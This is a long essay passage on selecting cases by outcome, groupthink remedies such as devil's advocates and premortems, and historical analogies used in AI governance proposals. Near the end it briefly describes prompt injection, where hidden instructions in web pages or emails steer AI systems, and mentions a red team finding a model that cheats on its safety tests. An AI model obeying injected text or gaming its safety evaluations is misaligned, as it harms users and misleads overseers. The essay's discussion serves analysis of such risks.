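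Collier and Mahoney reject the test for a different reason. Skocpol had limited her theory to wealthy, ambitious agrarian states that had never been colonies, and had explicitly excluded Mexico and Bolivia, so in their view Geddes's cases don't bear on it. A writer on fiascos can likewise limit a lesson to, say, small groups of officials in a military crisis. This is legitimate and often wise, but the writer then needs a separate argument to apply the lesson to an AI company.

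Choosing when to end a study can have a similar effect. Geddes criticises the economist Albert Hirschman, whose study of inflation in Chile stopped in 1961. Inflation had fallen from 33 per cent in both 1958 and 1959 to 5 per cent in 1960 and 10 per cent in 1961, and Hirschman suggested that rival groups might eventually learn that pushing prices up was futile. Inflation soon rose again. Collier and Mahoney reply that he had also allowed for the opposite result, in a sentence that Geddes left out when she quoted him. The end date can still mislead, since an author writing about well-run organisations in 1985 could easily have included NASA, which had not yet lost a shuttle.

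### Books about successes

Business books usually make the opposite mistake and draw their lessons mainly from successful firms. Jerker Denrell studied what happens when people learn this way, as Krakovsky (2004) describes. He tells his students that all successful executives brush their teeth. Nobody would call this the cause of their success, but he thinks popular advice often has no better basis. For example, books recommend focusing on a single core business and list successful firms that did so. Denrell says Kodak and Xerox show that focused companies can also do very badly over time.

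The idea came to Denrell in a seminar on people who had founded several companies. The speaker said that these founders were unusually persistent after early failures and won support from people who were sceptical at first. It struck Denrell that a person would need the same qualities to fail spectacularly, since a founder who gives up early or can't raise money won't lose much.

Risk-taking is the clearest case. In a hypothetical group of 200 firms, 100 take big risks and 100 play safe. Half of the risky firms do brilliantly and half collapse, while all the safe ones do tolerably well. Someone who studies only the brilliant firms will find that all of them were bold, and an investigator of the collapses will find the same, though they will probably call it recklessness. Both are right about the firms they studied. A reader of both studies will at least notice that boldness appears in each,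 but will learn nothing about the 100 safe firms, which neither study includes.

Denrell thinks the problem is partly missing data, because firms with bad strategies close or change course and leave little to study. Governments have nearly the opposite problem, because their disasters produce commissions, testimony and memoirs, while their quiet successes leave records that no one reads. He also thinks psychology matters. People call the same behaviour visionary when it works and reckless when it fails, which is an example of outcome bias. When he asked some specialists in "best practices" whether they had studied failures, they said "we haven't looked at failures, but that's because we're interested in success".

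### How fame picks the cases

Most people who cite a fiasco use one that comes to mind rather than searching for a suitable case, and the events that come to mind are recent, dramatic or already famous. Jeffrey Record's paper on historical analogies in American foreign policy concentrates on perhaps the two most influential ones, the Munich conference of 1938 and the Vietnam War, which are both failures. Successes are hard to remember because often nothing happened. When a threat of retaliation deters an attack, for example, there may be no crisis to name. Collier and Mahoney describe a dispute over studies of deterrence in which Christopher Achen and Duncan Snidal complained that the case studies dealt almost entirely with crises where deterrence had already failed, and listed this way of choosing cases among the "inferential felonies".

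The best-known study of what such analogies do to a decision is about Vietnam. In 1965 President Lyndon Johnson's government began a sustained bombing campaign against North Vietnam and sent large numbers of ground troops to the South. Khong (1992), in *Analogies at War*, used interviews with senior officials and newly declassified documents to argue that three analogies can account for these choices:

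- **Munich**, where Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia, suggested that giving way to an aggressor leads to a bigger war.
- **Korea** suggested that American troops could save the southern half of a divided country, but also that pushing too far north might bring in China.
- **Dien Bien Phu**, the French defeat in Vietnam in 1954, suggested that a Western army would lose there. George Ball, the under secretary of state, used the French experience to argue against sending more troops.

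Politicians often cite history just to justify what they already want to do. Khong argues that in this case officials also used analogies to make sense of the situation and work out what to do. He draws on psychology to explain why policymakers often use analogies poorly.

The lesson people take from an event depends heavily on which part of it they remember. Janis listed Korea as a fiasco, yet some officials in 1965 took it as proof that intervention could succeed. He also listed the escalation in Vietnam, so a government that was consciously trying to learn from famous failures produced another, which has supplied analogies ever since. Miller, in *How a misguided Vietnam analogy sealed the Afghanistan disaster* (2021), argues that policymakers who saw Afghanistan as another Vietnam did not recognise the dangers that the comparison posed to their own strategy.

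Other scholars dispute how much the analogies mattered in 1965. Gavan Duffy criticised Khong for giving too much weight to what leaders thought and too little to the circumstances that constrained them. Khong (2002), in *The Agent–Structure Debate and America's Vietnam Options*, replied that Duffy had not judged the book by the outcomes it set out to explain. Duffy (2003), in *The Agent-Structure Co-Constitution and the Vietnam Commitment Decisions*, answered that this defence rested on a false opposition between people and circumstances. If Duffy is right, a president using different analogies might still have sent the troops.

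The 1965 decisions on Vietnam are famous because the war went badly, so they can't show that analogies generally lead governments astray. In the missile crisis, Robert Kennedy argued against a surprise air strike on Cuba by comparing it to Pearl Harbor, and most people think the decision not to strike turned out well. Vietnam does show that a government can study vivid precedents seriously and still choose badly.

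### What failures alone can establish

Some claims can be tested by studying only failures. Dion (2011), in *Evidência e Inferência em Estudos Comparados*, the Portuguese translation of an article from 1998, defends selecting cases by their outcome as the right way to test a necessary condition, which must be present for the outcome to occur. To test whether a revolution requires a crisis of the state, a researcher should collect revolutions and check whether a crisis came before each one. A single revolution without a crisis refutes the claim. Crises that led to no revolution are irrelevant, because the claim is not that a crisis is enough to cause a revolution.

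Dion also shows that a few cases can be enough to support the claim that a condition is necessary. He gives even odds to two possibilities: either every revolution requires a crisis, or a crisis precedes half of them by coincidence. A first revolution with a crisis raises the probability that crises are necessary from 50 to 67 per cent. Four in a row raise it to 94 per cent, and a fifth raises it above 95. Each matching case has a likelihood ratio of 2, because a crisis is certain if crises are necessary and has a one-half chance if they are not.

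This works only when the condition is fairly rare. If crises were so common that 80 per cent of revolutions would have one even if crises were not necessary, each matching case would multiply the odds that they are necessary by only 1.25. By the same arithmetic, it would take 14 matching cases in a row to pass 95 per cent. If the figure were 90 per cent, it would take 28. Dion admits that some necessary conditions are trivial, such as oxygen for a presidential election. Other conditions are always present without being necessary. Every presidential election comes after a graduation ceremony but does not depend on one.

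Geddes's table on Latin America therefore supports different verdicts, depending on what the claim about defeat in war is.

| Claim | Cases against it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Defeat always leads to revolution | Seven defeats with no revolution | Fails |
| Revolution never happens without defeat | Mexico in 1910, Nicaragua in 1979 | Fails, unless lesser threats count |
| Defeat makes revolution more likely | No single case could refute it | Weak support, 1 in 8 against 1 in 18 or 1 in 34 |

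Geddes noted that a looser definition of threat might cover Mexico and Nicaragua, but would also add dozens of country-years (one country in one year) with a threat and no revolution. Dion answers that those dozens would not matter if the claim is only that threat is necessary for revolution.

Studies of groupthink also contain claims about necessary conditions. The claim that a major failure requires groupthink can be refuted without studying any successes, because the *Mayaguez* and Iran rescue missions both went badly after fairly careful deliberation. Janis held that groupthink requires at least moderate cohesion, which a researcher could properly test on cases of groupthink alone. But Dion warns that sceptics won't accept a claim that something requires a "domestic crisis" if the writer stretches the term to fit every case. Janis came close to doing this when he redefined the Watergate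 group.

Dion also advises choosing cases that differ in as many other ways as possible, so that a shared feature is less likely to come from shared circumstances. The usual pair of fiascos fits this advice, because an amphibious landing and a shuttle launch have little in common. In both cases, the experts' doubts stopped with people who were arguing for the project. Two cases can't show that this is necessary for a disaster, but the differences between them make it a more plausible hypothesis than if both had been rocket launches.

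Collier and Mahoney defend failure-only studies on broader grounds. When researchers know too little about a kind of event to define or measure it well, they may learn more from studying one or two instances closely than from a large comparison. Failure-only studies are also a good source of new explanations, and they let researchers rule out causes that some of the cases lack. Geddes agrees that they are ideal for finding out how something happened, and objects only when researchers treat the result as a test. *Paired comparison and theory development considerations for case selection* adds that researchers often need to do a lot of work on a case before they know whether it had the suspected cause, and argues for reconsidering the rule against choosing cases by outcome.

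A single case can also prove that something is possible, which is sometimes all a designer needs to know. If a warning can fail to reach the final approver, and a rule giving engineers a direct line to that person is easy to adopt, it hardly matters whether the problem occurs in 1 per cent of launches or 20 per cent. The frequency matters a great deal for a burdensome rule, such as a six-month delay before every release.

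### Adding decisions that went well

Studying a fairly small number of successes can correct much of the problem. In the invented example, the official didn't know whether symptoms appear in 60 per cent of sound decisions or in 10 per cent. If researchers drew ten sound decisions at random, they would find symptoms in at least four of them about 95 per cent of the time if the true rate were 60 per cent, and about 1 per cent of the time if it were 10 per cent. Ten cases would therefore distinguish between the two rates almost as well as a much larger study. The researchers would still need a separate count to learn how common fiascos are, because a sample of 50 fiascos and 50 successes has a failure rate of 50 per cent whatever the true rate is.

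The successes have to be comparable, though. Janis chose his two, the Marshall Plan and the missile crisis, himself, and such famous triumphs are as unusual as famous fiascos. A better comparison would be ordinary decisions by the same organisation on the same kind of problem. Ideally, the people who score the meetings for symptoms of groupthink would not know how each decision turned out. Records of ordinary decisions are hard to find, because presidential commissions don't investigate safe shuttle flights.

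NASA's engineering records of its safe flights change how some of the evidence about *Challenger* looks. A manager waived a formal constraint on launching before the last flight, but the same manager had also waived it before earlier flights that returned safely. An investigator who examined only the last flight might well take the waiver for the fatal mistake. With the earlier flights included, the waiver does little to show that a particular launch would fail (its likelihood ratio is close to 1). This doesn't clear NASA, because the waivers kept the shuttle flying with a bad joint, which made every flight riskier.

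Including the flights without damage makes temperature look more important, because most of the warm flights had no heat damage. Edward Tufte essentially criticized the engineers for selecting on the outcome by leaving the undamaged flights out of their charts.

Studying only failures is especially misleading about safeguards. Dion discusses work by Richard Lebow, who examined 13 crises in which one state tested another's commitment. In eight of them, the defending state had met all four conditions that are necessary for success according to deterrence theory, and deterrence failed anyway. Lebow took this as evidence against the theory. But he studied only crises, so he could not have seen any case where the conditions were met and deterrence worked.

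Someone who judges independent review by looking only at disasters can make the same mistake. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 projects have an independent reviewer, and that review halves the chance of failure from 10 per cent to 5. Then 45 of the reviewed projects will fail, along with 10 of the others. Investigators who study only the 55 failures will find that 82 per cent of them had a reviewer, and may well conclude that review does not work.

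## Whether the remedies drawn from fiascos improve decisions

An investigator who looks only at disasters may reject a safeguard that works, and a reformer may trust one that does nothing because the diagnosis behind it sounds right. Many Victorian reformers wrongly believed that foul air from rotting waste caused cholera, but the sewers they built kept the waste out of the drinking water, and cholera declined. Psychologists are right that hindsight bias exists, yet warning people about it has no detectable effect. Only testing can show whether Janis's remedies work, since they might succeed even though he was probably wrong about cohesion, or fail even though people do keep quiet in meetings.

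### Janis's list

As Aldag and Fuller list them, his main suggestions were:

- The leader asks everyone for doubts and objections, and does not open by stating a preference.
- Members talk the matter over with trusted associates outside the group and report the reactions.
- Outside experts come to meetings and challenge members' views.
- If there is a rival, the group spends time on warning signals and on different readings of the rival's intentions.
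- The group sometimes splits into subgroups that meet separately.
- Once the group has a preliminary agreement, it holds a "second-chance" meeting to reconsider.
- The group uses some technique that provokes disagreement, such as appointing a member as critic.

Aldag and Fuller point out that supporters of this advice assume, but seldom state, that groups make better decisions when they avoid groupthink. Janis himself wrote in 1989 only that such steps would tend to improve the decision-making process.

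Experiments on leaders partly support impartial leadership. Impartial leaders hear more options, although nobody has clearly shown that their groups then choose better. Hardly anyone seems to have tested subgroups or second-chance meetings separately. Esser describes one case study of a group that escaped groupthink, the jury in the trial of the carmaker John DeLorean. Neck and Moorhead found five of the conditions for groupthink but none of the symptoms, and gave most of the credit to the jury's methodical procedure. But the jury also had no leader pushing for one verdict, so the case can't show which of the two mattered.

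### Appointed critics and real ones

Most of the experiments concern devil's advocacy, in which an appointed critic argues against whatever the group favours. In a related technique, dialectical inquiry, the critic also proposes an alternative. The psychologist Charles Schwenk combined the early research on devil's advocates in a 1990 meta-analysis. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), he found that individuals who heard a devil's advocate made better judgements than those who didn't. Valacich and Schwenk report in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* that, in past research, groups using either technique also did better than groups that relied on expert advice without organised conflict.

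Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, counted 52 studies of these techniques over fifty years. The experiments, mostly on students, favour devil's advocacy, while the case and field studies, mostly on practising managers, support dialectical inquiry. Fjermestad suspects that leadership may partly explain the difference, since only the field studies involved real leaders. The field studies are closer to real decisions, but executives who agree to a formal debate about their own strategy may already be unusually open to criticism, which may explain some of the benefit attributed to the technique.

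These comparisons show that a critic is probably better than no critic, but not whether the critic has to be sincere. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues tested this by having real and role-playing dissenters make identical arguments, as she explains in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In an earlier experiment, people who heard a devil's advocate mostly thought of more reasons for the view they already held. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) then compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one known to agree with the assigned position, one known to disagree with it, and one whose own view was unknown. The sincere dissenter led to more and better solutions than any of the three. Perhaps people discount an objection that someone was assigned to make, but assume that a colleague who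 risks being unpopular has a reason.

For *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002), Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey put 201 employees and managers into groups of three. In some groups all three members had separately favoured the same option, and in others one member had favoured a different one. Some groups also used a devil's advocate. Real disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to reduce groups' tendency to look mainly for information that supported their favourite option. This is evidence about how groups search for information, though, and a group can search fairly and still choose badly.

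When nobody disagrees, an appointed critic may still be worth having. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that only talked, but they also had more personal conflict. Nemeth thinks many managers want the benefits of dissent "without the conflict or dislike" that comes with it. They have some reason to worry. When De Dreu and Weingart combined studies of teams at work, they found that teams with more disagreement tended to perform worse, even when the disagreement was about the task rather than personalities. Poor performance might instead cause the disagreement, since failing teams have more to argue about.

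A company can't order somebody to disagree sincerely, but it can find out who already does by asking each member for a written view before the meeting, and then make sure that person attends.

### Facts that only one member knows

Groups mostly discuss what every member already knows, even though they are supposed to decide better than individuals because their members know different things. Psychologists study this with an exercise called a hidden profile, in which the best option looks mediocre to each member and becomes clearly best only when they combine their facts. In the first one, which Stasser and Titus ran in 1985, 83 per cent of groups chose the best option when every member had all the information, but only 18 per cent did when each member had part of it.

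*Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) reports the most useful experiment for judging Janis's advice. Groups of three students had to choose an airline pilot from four candidates. Each student saw only six of the ten attributes written for each candidate.

| | All the information | What each student saw |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate C | 7 good points, 3 bad | 3 good, 3 bad |
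| Each of the other three | 4 good points, 6 bad | 4 good, 2 bad |

Each student privately chose a favourite, and the researchers then formed groups whose members agreed or disagreed. The groups talked without their notes for as long as they liked and had to reach a unanimous decision.

| Group | Chose Candidate C |
|---|---|
| Everyone had all the information | 19 of 19 (100%) |
| All favoured the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
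| Members disagreed, and all were wrong | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Members disagreed, and one favoured C | 26 of 42 (62%) |

Disagreement seems to have helped even when nobody began with the right answer. The groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes on average, compared with 15 for those that agreed, and brought up 71 per cent of the available information, compared with 54 per cent. In one of the groups that agreed, the members just told each other their favourite and chose it, without exchanging any information. The results were much the same whether one member disagreed with the other two or all three favoured different candidates.

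The evidence that disagreement helps when everyone is wrong is fairly thin. If one more of the 28 like-minded groups had chosen Candidate C, the gap between 7 and 26 per cent would no longer have been statistically significant. An earlier experiment by Stasser and Titus found no benefit, with 12 per cent of divided groups choosing correctly, against 24 per cent of groups whose members began with information favouring the same option. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues also could not assign students to groups entirely at random, because the groups depended on which candidate each student preferred. There is much stronger evidence that groups benefit from having a member who is already right, but that is less surprising, and nobody knows in advance which dissenter is right.

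The exercise was also easier than real life because students learned from the instructions that each member knew something the others didn't and that one candidate was clearly the best. Kennedy's advisers had no assurance that any of their options was clearly the best.

Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 hidden-profile studies in a 2012 meta-analysis. Groups whose members had different information were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members each had all the information, and groups that shared more of their information in discussion decided better. Klocke (2007) describes a similar pattern outside hidden profiles, in a study of business students who ran a simulated company. Teams performed better when outside observers rated them as more careful about goals, alternatives and risks.

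A simple remedy is to write everything down. In *Listing and Structuring of Discussion Content*, participants asked to list all the information about every option in an organised form were more likely to identify both the best option and the worst. Meeting in person may also help. In *Zooming in and Zoning out*, classroom teams choosing the best of three planets for humans to colonise made worse decisions when they met remotely. Lu, Yuan and McLeod had found no effect from the medium of communication, but most of their studies were done before video calls were common.

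Pooling information helps a group only if at least one member has the information the decision requires. The officials who approved the *Challenger* launch would not have been helped by listing what they knew, because none of them had heard the engineers' objection.

### Imagining that the plan has failed

The premortem is newer than Janis's list, but it is also meant to get quiet people to speak. The psychologist Gary Klein described it for managers in *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007). The leader tells the team to imagine that the project has failed badly. Each member writes down every reason they can think of, they take turns reading out one reason at a time, and the leader then looks for ways to strengthen the plan. Naming a weakness no longer looks disloyal because it is part of the exercise. In one of Klein's examples, a previously silent member pointed out that a program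 for planning air campaigns would run too slowly on the laptops used in the field. The developers turned out to have a shortcut that they had been reluctant to mention.

Collins, in *The premortem*, calls the research on premortems thin. Klein cited a 1989 experiment as showing that people who imagine an event has already happened become 30 per cent better at correctly identifying reasons for it. Collins points out that these people produced about 30 per cent more reasons. The experimenters never assessed whether the reasons were any good.

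Most later experiments measured confidence. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) had 178 students assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak, using one of five methods. According to Collins, the premortem reduced their confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons or listing only cons. When the students then thought of solutions, confidence rose most in the premortem group. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, found a similar drop among 53 students who assessed a university's response to a security breach. In a second experiment, with 43 students, doing the premortem in a group lowered confidence no more than doing it alone.

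Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident before. Suppose a team gives its plan a 90 per cent chance of success, and a premortem brings this down to 70 per cent. The new estimate is more accurate if plans like this one succeed 60 per cent of the time, but less accurate if they succeed 90 per cent of the time, in which case the team may drop a good plan.

Larger and newer studies give reasons for caution. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021, with Annie Duke and Maurice Schweitzer) reports three preregistered studies and a pilot, with 2,345 people in total. Participants predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set health goals or solved anagrams. Premortems made them less confident, especially compared with imagining success, but also led them to blame the imagined failure more on things outside their control, such as luck or the weather. Those who did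 a premortem were no more likely than other participants to act to improve their results. These were individuals with personal goals, though, and a project team with a plan may find it easier to act on what it learns.

The best evidence for premortems comes from an experiment by Gallop and Bischoff (2016), which Collins also describes. They randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six, and trained each team in either brainstorming or the premortem. Every team then had 45 minutes to find the risks in adding a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. A panel of senior academics scored the results without knowing which method each team had used. The premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible, and proposed better changes to the plan. The scenario came from a real project, and the premortem teams were also better at spotting problems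 that the project's own staff had missed. Spotting such problems is a much more useful measure than confidence, but the experiment had only about 20 teams and none of them had to carry out its plan.

Premortems have also been studied in real tasks. Teams drawn from 52 Army cadets planned and carried out short field exercises, and they committed fewer fouls when they had done a premortem, with no extra planning time. The Energy Facility Contractors Group, an association of American nuclear contractors, reviewed 39 premortems held over almost eight years at the Savannah River nuclear site and concluded that the technique had greatly improved the teams' ability to identify risks. But the review judged the premortems by the risks they identified, not by whether the projects went better, and the group was writing up the technique as a best practice.

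Premortems can also cause problems in government. Miller and Rosenblum (2017), who have used them there, warn that news of a premortem may leak and weaken support for a strategy, and that participants may use the exercise to water down a plan. They therefore held theirs quietly, in a trusted group, with no written record. This probably makes participants franker, but if the plan fails, nobody will have a record made beforehand to compare with accounts given in hindsight.

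### Critics and committees at AI companies

Frontier developers use arrangements that resemble some of these remedies. In 2024 Anthropic set up an internal team to look for flaws in its own methods for making models safe. OpenAI's 2025 framework for severe risks had an internal safety advisory group review the evidence and advise the company's leaders, who made the decision. No published study seems to have tested whether arrangements like these improve release decisions.

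The research on dissent suggests choosing internal critics who already have doubts. But Nemeth's dissenters could only argue, while a technical team can run experiments. If the team shows that a model cheats on its safety tests, the result is just as important whether or not the team was sceptical beforehand. Genuine doubt probably matters more for how hard people look for problems, and for the many questions about release that experiments can't settle.

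Safety committees more closely resemble the hidden-profile experiments. One member may know what the testers found, another how customers will use the model, and a third which safeguards are unfinished. The committee could collect each member's judgement in writing before anyone speaks, then put all the evidence on a single list. Both steps take little effort, and the experiments give some support to each. But the students in those experiments were strangers choosing an imaginary pilot, and nobody's bonus or launch date depended on the result. Pressure over bonuses and launch dates could easily turn a second-chance meeting into a formality if the company has already announced the release.

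A developer could test some of these remedies on its many small release decisions, such as whether to ship an update or give a model access to a new tool. It could choose at random which reviews begin with written judgements or a premortem, and then count the serious problems that each kind of review missed. If ordinary reviews missed a serious problem in 20 per cent of releases and the new procedure halved that, the developer would need about 400 releases to have a good chance of detecting the difference. That may be possible for small updates, but not for major new models, where a mistake would probably matter most.

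## How AI governance proposals use past failures, and whether the lessons carry over

A developer can hardly run a randomised trial on its riskiest releases, so people who propose rules for AI often look for evidence in other industries. Some want only to show that a disaster can happen, and a single case is enough for that. Others propose a particular rule, which will help only if whatever made it useful in the original industry is also present at an AI company.

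### Accidents as warnings

*Organizational Risks*, part of a 2023 overview of catastrophic AI risks by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, draws on four accidents: the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, and the 1979 escape of anthrax from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, which killed at least 66 people. In the view of Hendrycks and his colleagues, none of the four organisations faced much competitive pressure. If they are right, AI companies could have a catastrophe even if they stopped racing each other.

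One example is enough to show that disasters can happen without a race, but *Challenger* is a weak one. The space race had mostly ended by 1986, but NASA had promised far more flights than it could manage, and Hendrycks and his colleagues themselves write that keeping up the launch pace took precedence over safety. An engineer who wants to wait for warmer weather probably feels much the same pressure whether the deadline comes from a rival or from the agency's own plans. The anthrax leak is a better example, since investigators attributed it to a procedural mistake and poor maintenance.

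The same accidents also support a warning based on how AI differs from nuclear power. Nuclear engineers work from well-established theory and test their components to extremes, yet reactors still have accidents. AI developers don't understand the inner workings of their own models, so they should expect more surprises. As a remedy, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend a safety culture, in which staff treat safety as a goal, report mistakes without fear and expect things to fail. They cite operators of reactors, aircraft carriers and air traffic control systems who have avoided catastrophe for long periods. These examples are all successes, so they can't show whether less careful operators would have done just as well. The operators also run machines that people understand far better than AI models, which makes it less certain that the remedy would work for AI. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge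 that such practices are no panacea and would have to change for AI.

Other writers apply one mechanism from *Challenger*, the normalization of deviance, to AI products. The security researcher Johann Rehberger did so in a December 2025 essay, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. Rehberger worries mainly about prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in something an AI system will read, such as a web page or an email. Companies let their systems act on text that an attacker could have written. Usually nothing goes wrong, so they become less careful or drop human checks. In Rehberger's words, they "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

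This is one of the more careful uses of the shuttle story, because it explains how the same process would work in AI. The analogy probably understates the danger. Attackers deliberately search for weaknesses, whereas cold weather coincided with weak joints by chance, and a product may have a clean record only because nobody has yet tried hard to break it.

Writers continued to cite past failures in the second half of 2026. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) cites the official reports on *Challenger* and Three Mile Island. In *AI companies are at risk of making Silicon Valley's harmful mistakes*, Werdmuller (2026) compared AI companies to Facebook, which Amnesty International accuses of intensifying hatred against the Rohingya in Myanmar before the mass killings of 2017. He writes that Facebook's teams received at least fifteen warnings and prioritized other things. Fifteen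 warnings about the same danger are hard to dismiss as noise, even without knowing how many the teams received about other countries.

Bhardwaj's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* (October 2026) proposed the nuclear industry's self-regulation as a blueprint for AI. It describes the largest AI firms as hostages of one another, because one firm's recklessness may push the others to follow. Nuclear operators had a strong reason to police each other because the public was likely to blame all of them for one accident. American electricity companies also mostly served separate regions, so they could share safety information without helping a competitor. AI companies compete for the same customers, who can switch if they lose trust in one company, so each firm has less reason to help the rest unless an accident is bad enough to turn people against AI in general.

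### Tobacco, oil and the internet in California

California governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an AI safety bill in September 2024 and asked a group of scholars for advice. Their response, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), draws partly on three case studies.

| Case | What happened | Lesson for AI |
|---|---|---|
| The early internet | Engineers designed it for a small, trusted community. In 1988 a student's program spread to 5–10 per cent of all connected machines within a day, and the underlying weaknesses remained. | Build in safety early, because early choices are hard to reverse |
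| Tobacco | Companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, while they publicly stressed doubt. | Require companies to disclose what they know, and check it |
| Oil | ExxonMobil's researchers forecast global warming with 63–83 per cent accuracy, while the company called such forecasts uncertain. | Have outsiders assess the risks, and act on good forecasts before the harm arrives |

Bommasani and colleagues say they looked for moments when regulation could have changed the outcome, drawing on newspapers, journal articles and government documents from the time. These sources help guard against hindsight, but the choice of moments is harder to protect because it depends on a guess about what would have happened with regulation.

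In the oil case, Bommasani and colleagues argue that independent assessment of the risks could have led to better policy. But they also report that the company's internal findings matched the projections of independent academics, so outsiders already had much of the evidence. Similarly, outside researchers had linked smoking to lung cancer by the early 1950s, but the first American warning label came in 1966. Perhaps governments lacked will more than information. A defender of independent assessment could reply that the companies' campaigns worked by making settled findings look disputed, and that the dispute would have ended if the companies had published their own research. That is plausible, and Bommasani and colleagues do say that transparency was not enough in the tobacco case. But these histories don't settle which explanation is right.

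Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that AI companies may differ from tobacco and oil companies in their motives and incentives. Some commenters on a draft thought the comparison unfair because AI companies already publish safety reports and frameworks voluntarily. Bommasani and colleagues reply that it is too early to know whether companies will live up to these declarations.

The lesson about disclosure applies when a company knows more than anyone else about its product's risks and would lose money by talking about them, even if the company isn't wicked. The first condition clearly holds for AI. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2024 index on which the main developers averaged 31 per cent for openness about how they reduce risks and 15 per cent for openness about their models' effects on the world. The second condition holds less clearly, because a company that publishes worrying test results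 may look either more dangerous or more responsible than a silent rival.

They also give three short examples of regulation that worked: pesticide rules, building codes and seat belts. American law required seat belts in new cars from 1968, nine years after Volvo introduced the modern kind, and 65 per cent of Americans still opposed laws on wearing them in 1984. By an official estimate, seat belts have since saved more than 8,900 lives a year. Including these examples is better than citing failures alone, and they show that an industry can thrive under strict rules. But all the main failures come from weak or late regulation and all the successes from firm regulation, so the reader sees no cases where strict rules did harm or light ones worked well.

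### The same history with other lessons

*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the American research organisation RAND, examines four technologies. Vermeer chose them because influential people already wanted to copy how governments had handled them, and because they differ a good deal from each other.

| Technology | What happened | When it might be a model for AI |
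|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | Dozens of countries could have built or acquired nuclear weapons, but only ten did | If AI is very dangerous, expensive to develop and dependent on physical things that inspectors can track |
| The internet | The American government paid for the early research, then left the standards to engineers and companies | If AI poses little danger |
| Encryption | The United States restricted exports, which hurt its software industry and weakened security, while determined users got strong encryption anyway | Mainly as a warning against trying to control software |
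| Genetic engineering | In the 1970s scientists paused risky experiments until they had agreed on safeguards, but in 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the first gene-edited babies despite the rules | If AI is dangerous but cheap to develop |

The internet appears in both studies, with nearly opposite lessons. Vermeer thinks its early development might be a best case for governance led by the private sector, while Bommasani and colleagues regard it as a missed chance to build in security. They hardly disagree about the facts, but Vermeer looks mostly at how fast the technology developed and spread, and Bommasani and colleagues mostly at its weaknesses. A designer who cites "the lesson of the internet" therefore has to say which result the lesson is about.

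Together, the two studies cover all four combinations of rules and results.

| | Went badly | Went well |
|---|---|---|
| **Weak or late rules** | Tobacco, oil, internet security | The growth of the internet |
| **Strict rules** | Export limits on encryption | Pesticides, building codes, seat belts |

These cases no longer favour either strict or light rules, and there are too few of them to show which combination is common. It is more useful to ask why strict rules worked for seat belts and failed for encryption. An inspector can check whether a car has belts, and belts don't make a car worse at driving. Encryption is mostly knowledge and software, which people can copy, and the export rules forced companies to sell a weaker product. A rule for AI could resemble either case. Officials can count advanced chips, so a limit on who may buy them looks more like the seat belt rules, while a ban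 on sharing a model's files looks more like the encryption rules.

Vermeer attributes success to agreement among the people a rule affects. His best evidence is how single fields changed over time. In 1979 the NSA, the American agency that intercepts foreign communications, began talking openly with academics about encryption research, and the two sides agreed on limits. Later the government left companies out of its decisions, agreement collapsed, and by about 2000 most of the export controls were gone. The 1970s pause on genetic experiments held, and it involved a fairly small community and a narrow technical question. Editing human embryos raised ethical questions on which far more people disagreed. These comparisons are more convincing than comparisons between different technologies, such as bombs and websites. But commercial interests grew in both fields over the same years, so money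 may have weakened both the agreement and the rules.

Vermeer (2024) concluded from this history that a pause in AI development would probably fail without wider agreement about the risks. One had already failed in 2023, when many of the people who called for it ignored it. He allowed that a serious incident might change this. Millar (2026), in *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge*, reports that in September 2026, amid a run of incidents that the companies themselves disclosed, the head of Anthropic called for slower progress on AI capabilities, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed the call. Agreement therefore looks closer than it did when Vermeer wrote, though endorsing a slowdown is much easier for a company than carrying one out.

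### Nuclear history

Nuclear technology is probably the most popular source of lessons. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw on it, and found that they do so in four areas:

- **The early years of a new technology.** Toby Ord, for example, found that Soviet spies had undermined the secrecy of the American bomb project. He concluded that AI developers should not put off safety work in the hope that a secret lead will give them time for it later.
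- **Rivalry between states.** One proposal adapts the idea of mutual assured destruction. States would deter a rival from seeking dominance through superintelligent AI by threatening to sabotage its AI infrastructure.
- **International bodies and treaties.** Many works discuss the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, as a model for AI, and most of them stress how hard it would be to copy.
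- **Safety rules within one country.** These works look at nuclear regulators, the law on who pays after an accident, and systems for reporting incidents.

Some of these writers admit serious limits. Ord notes that history doesn't directly show what would have happened otherwise. Zaidi and Dafoe, who studied early plans for international control of atomic energy, point out that they have only one case and that the historical record may be biased. Hatz's review has a similar limit because it left out works that made no recommendations for AI. A scholar who studied nuclear history and found nothing useful in it would probably not be among the 43. The review therefore shows how people use the analogy, but not how often they look for a lesson and don't find one.

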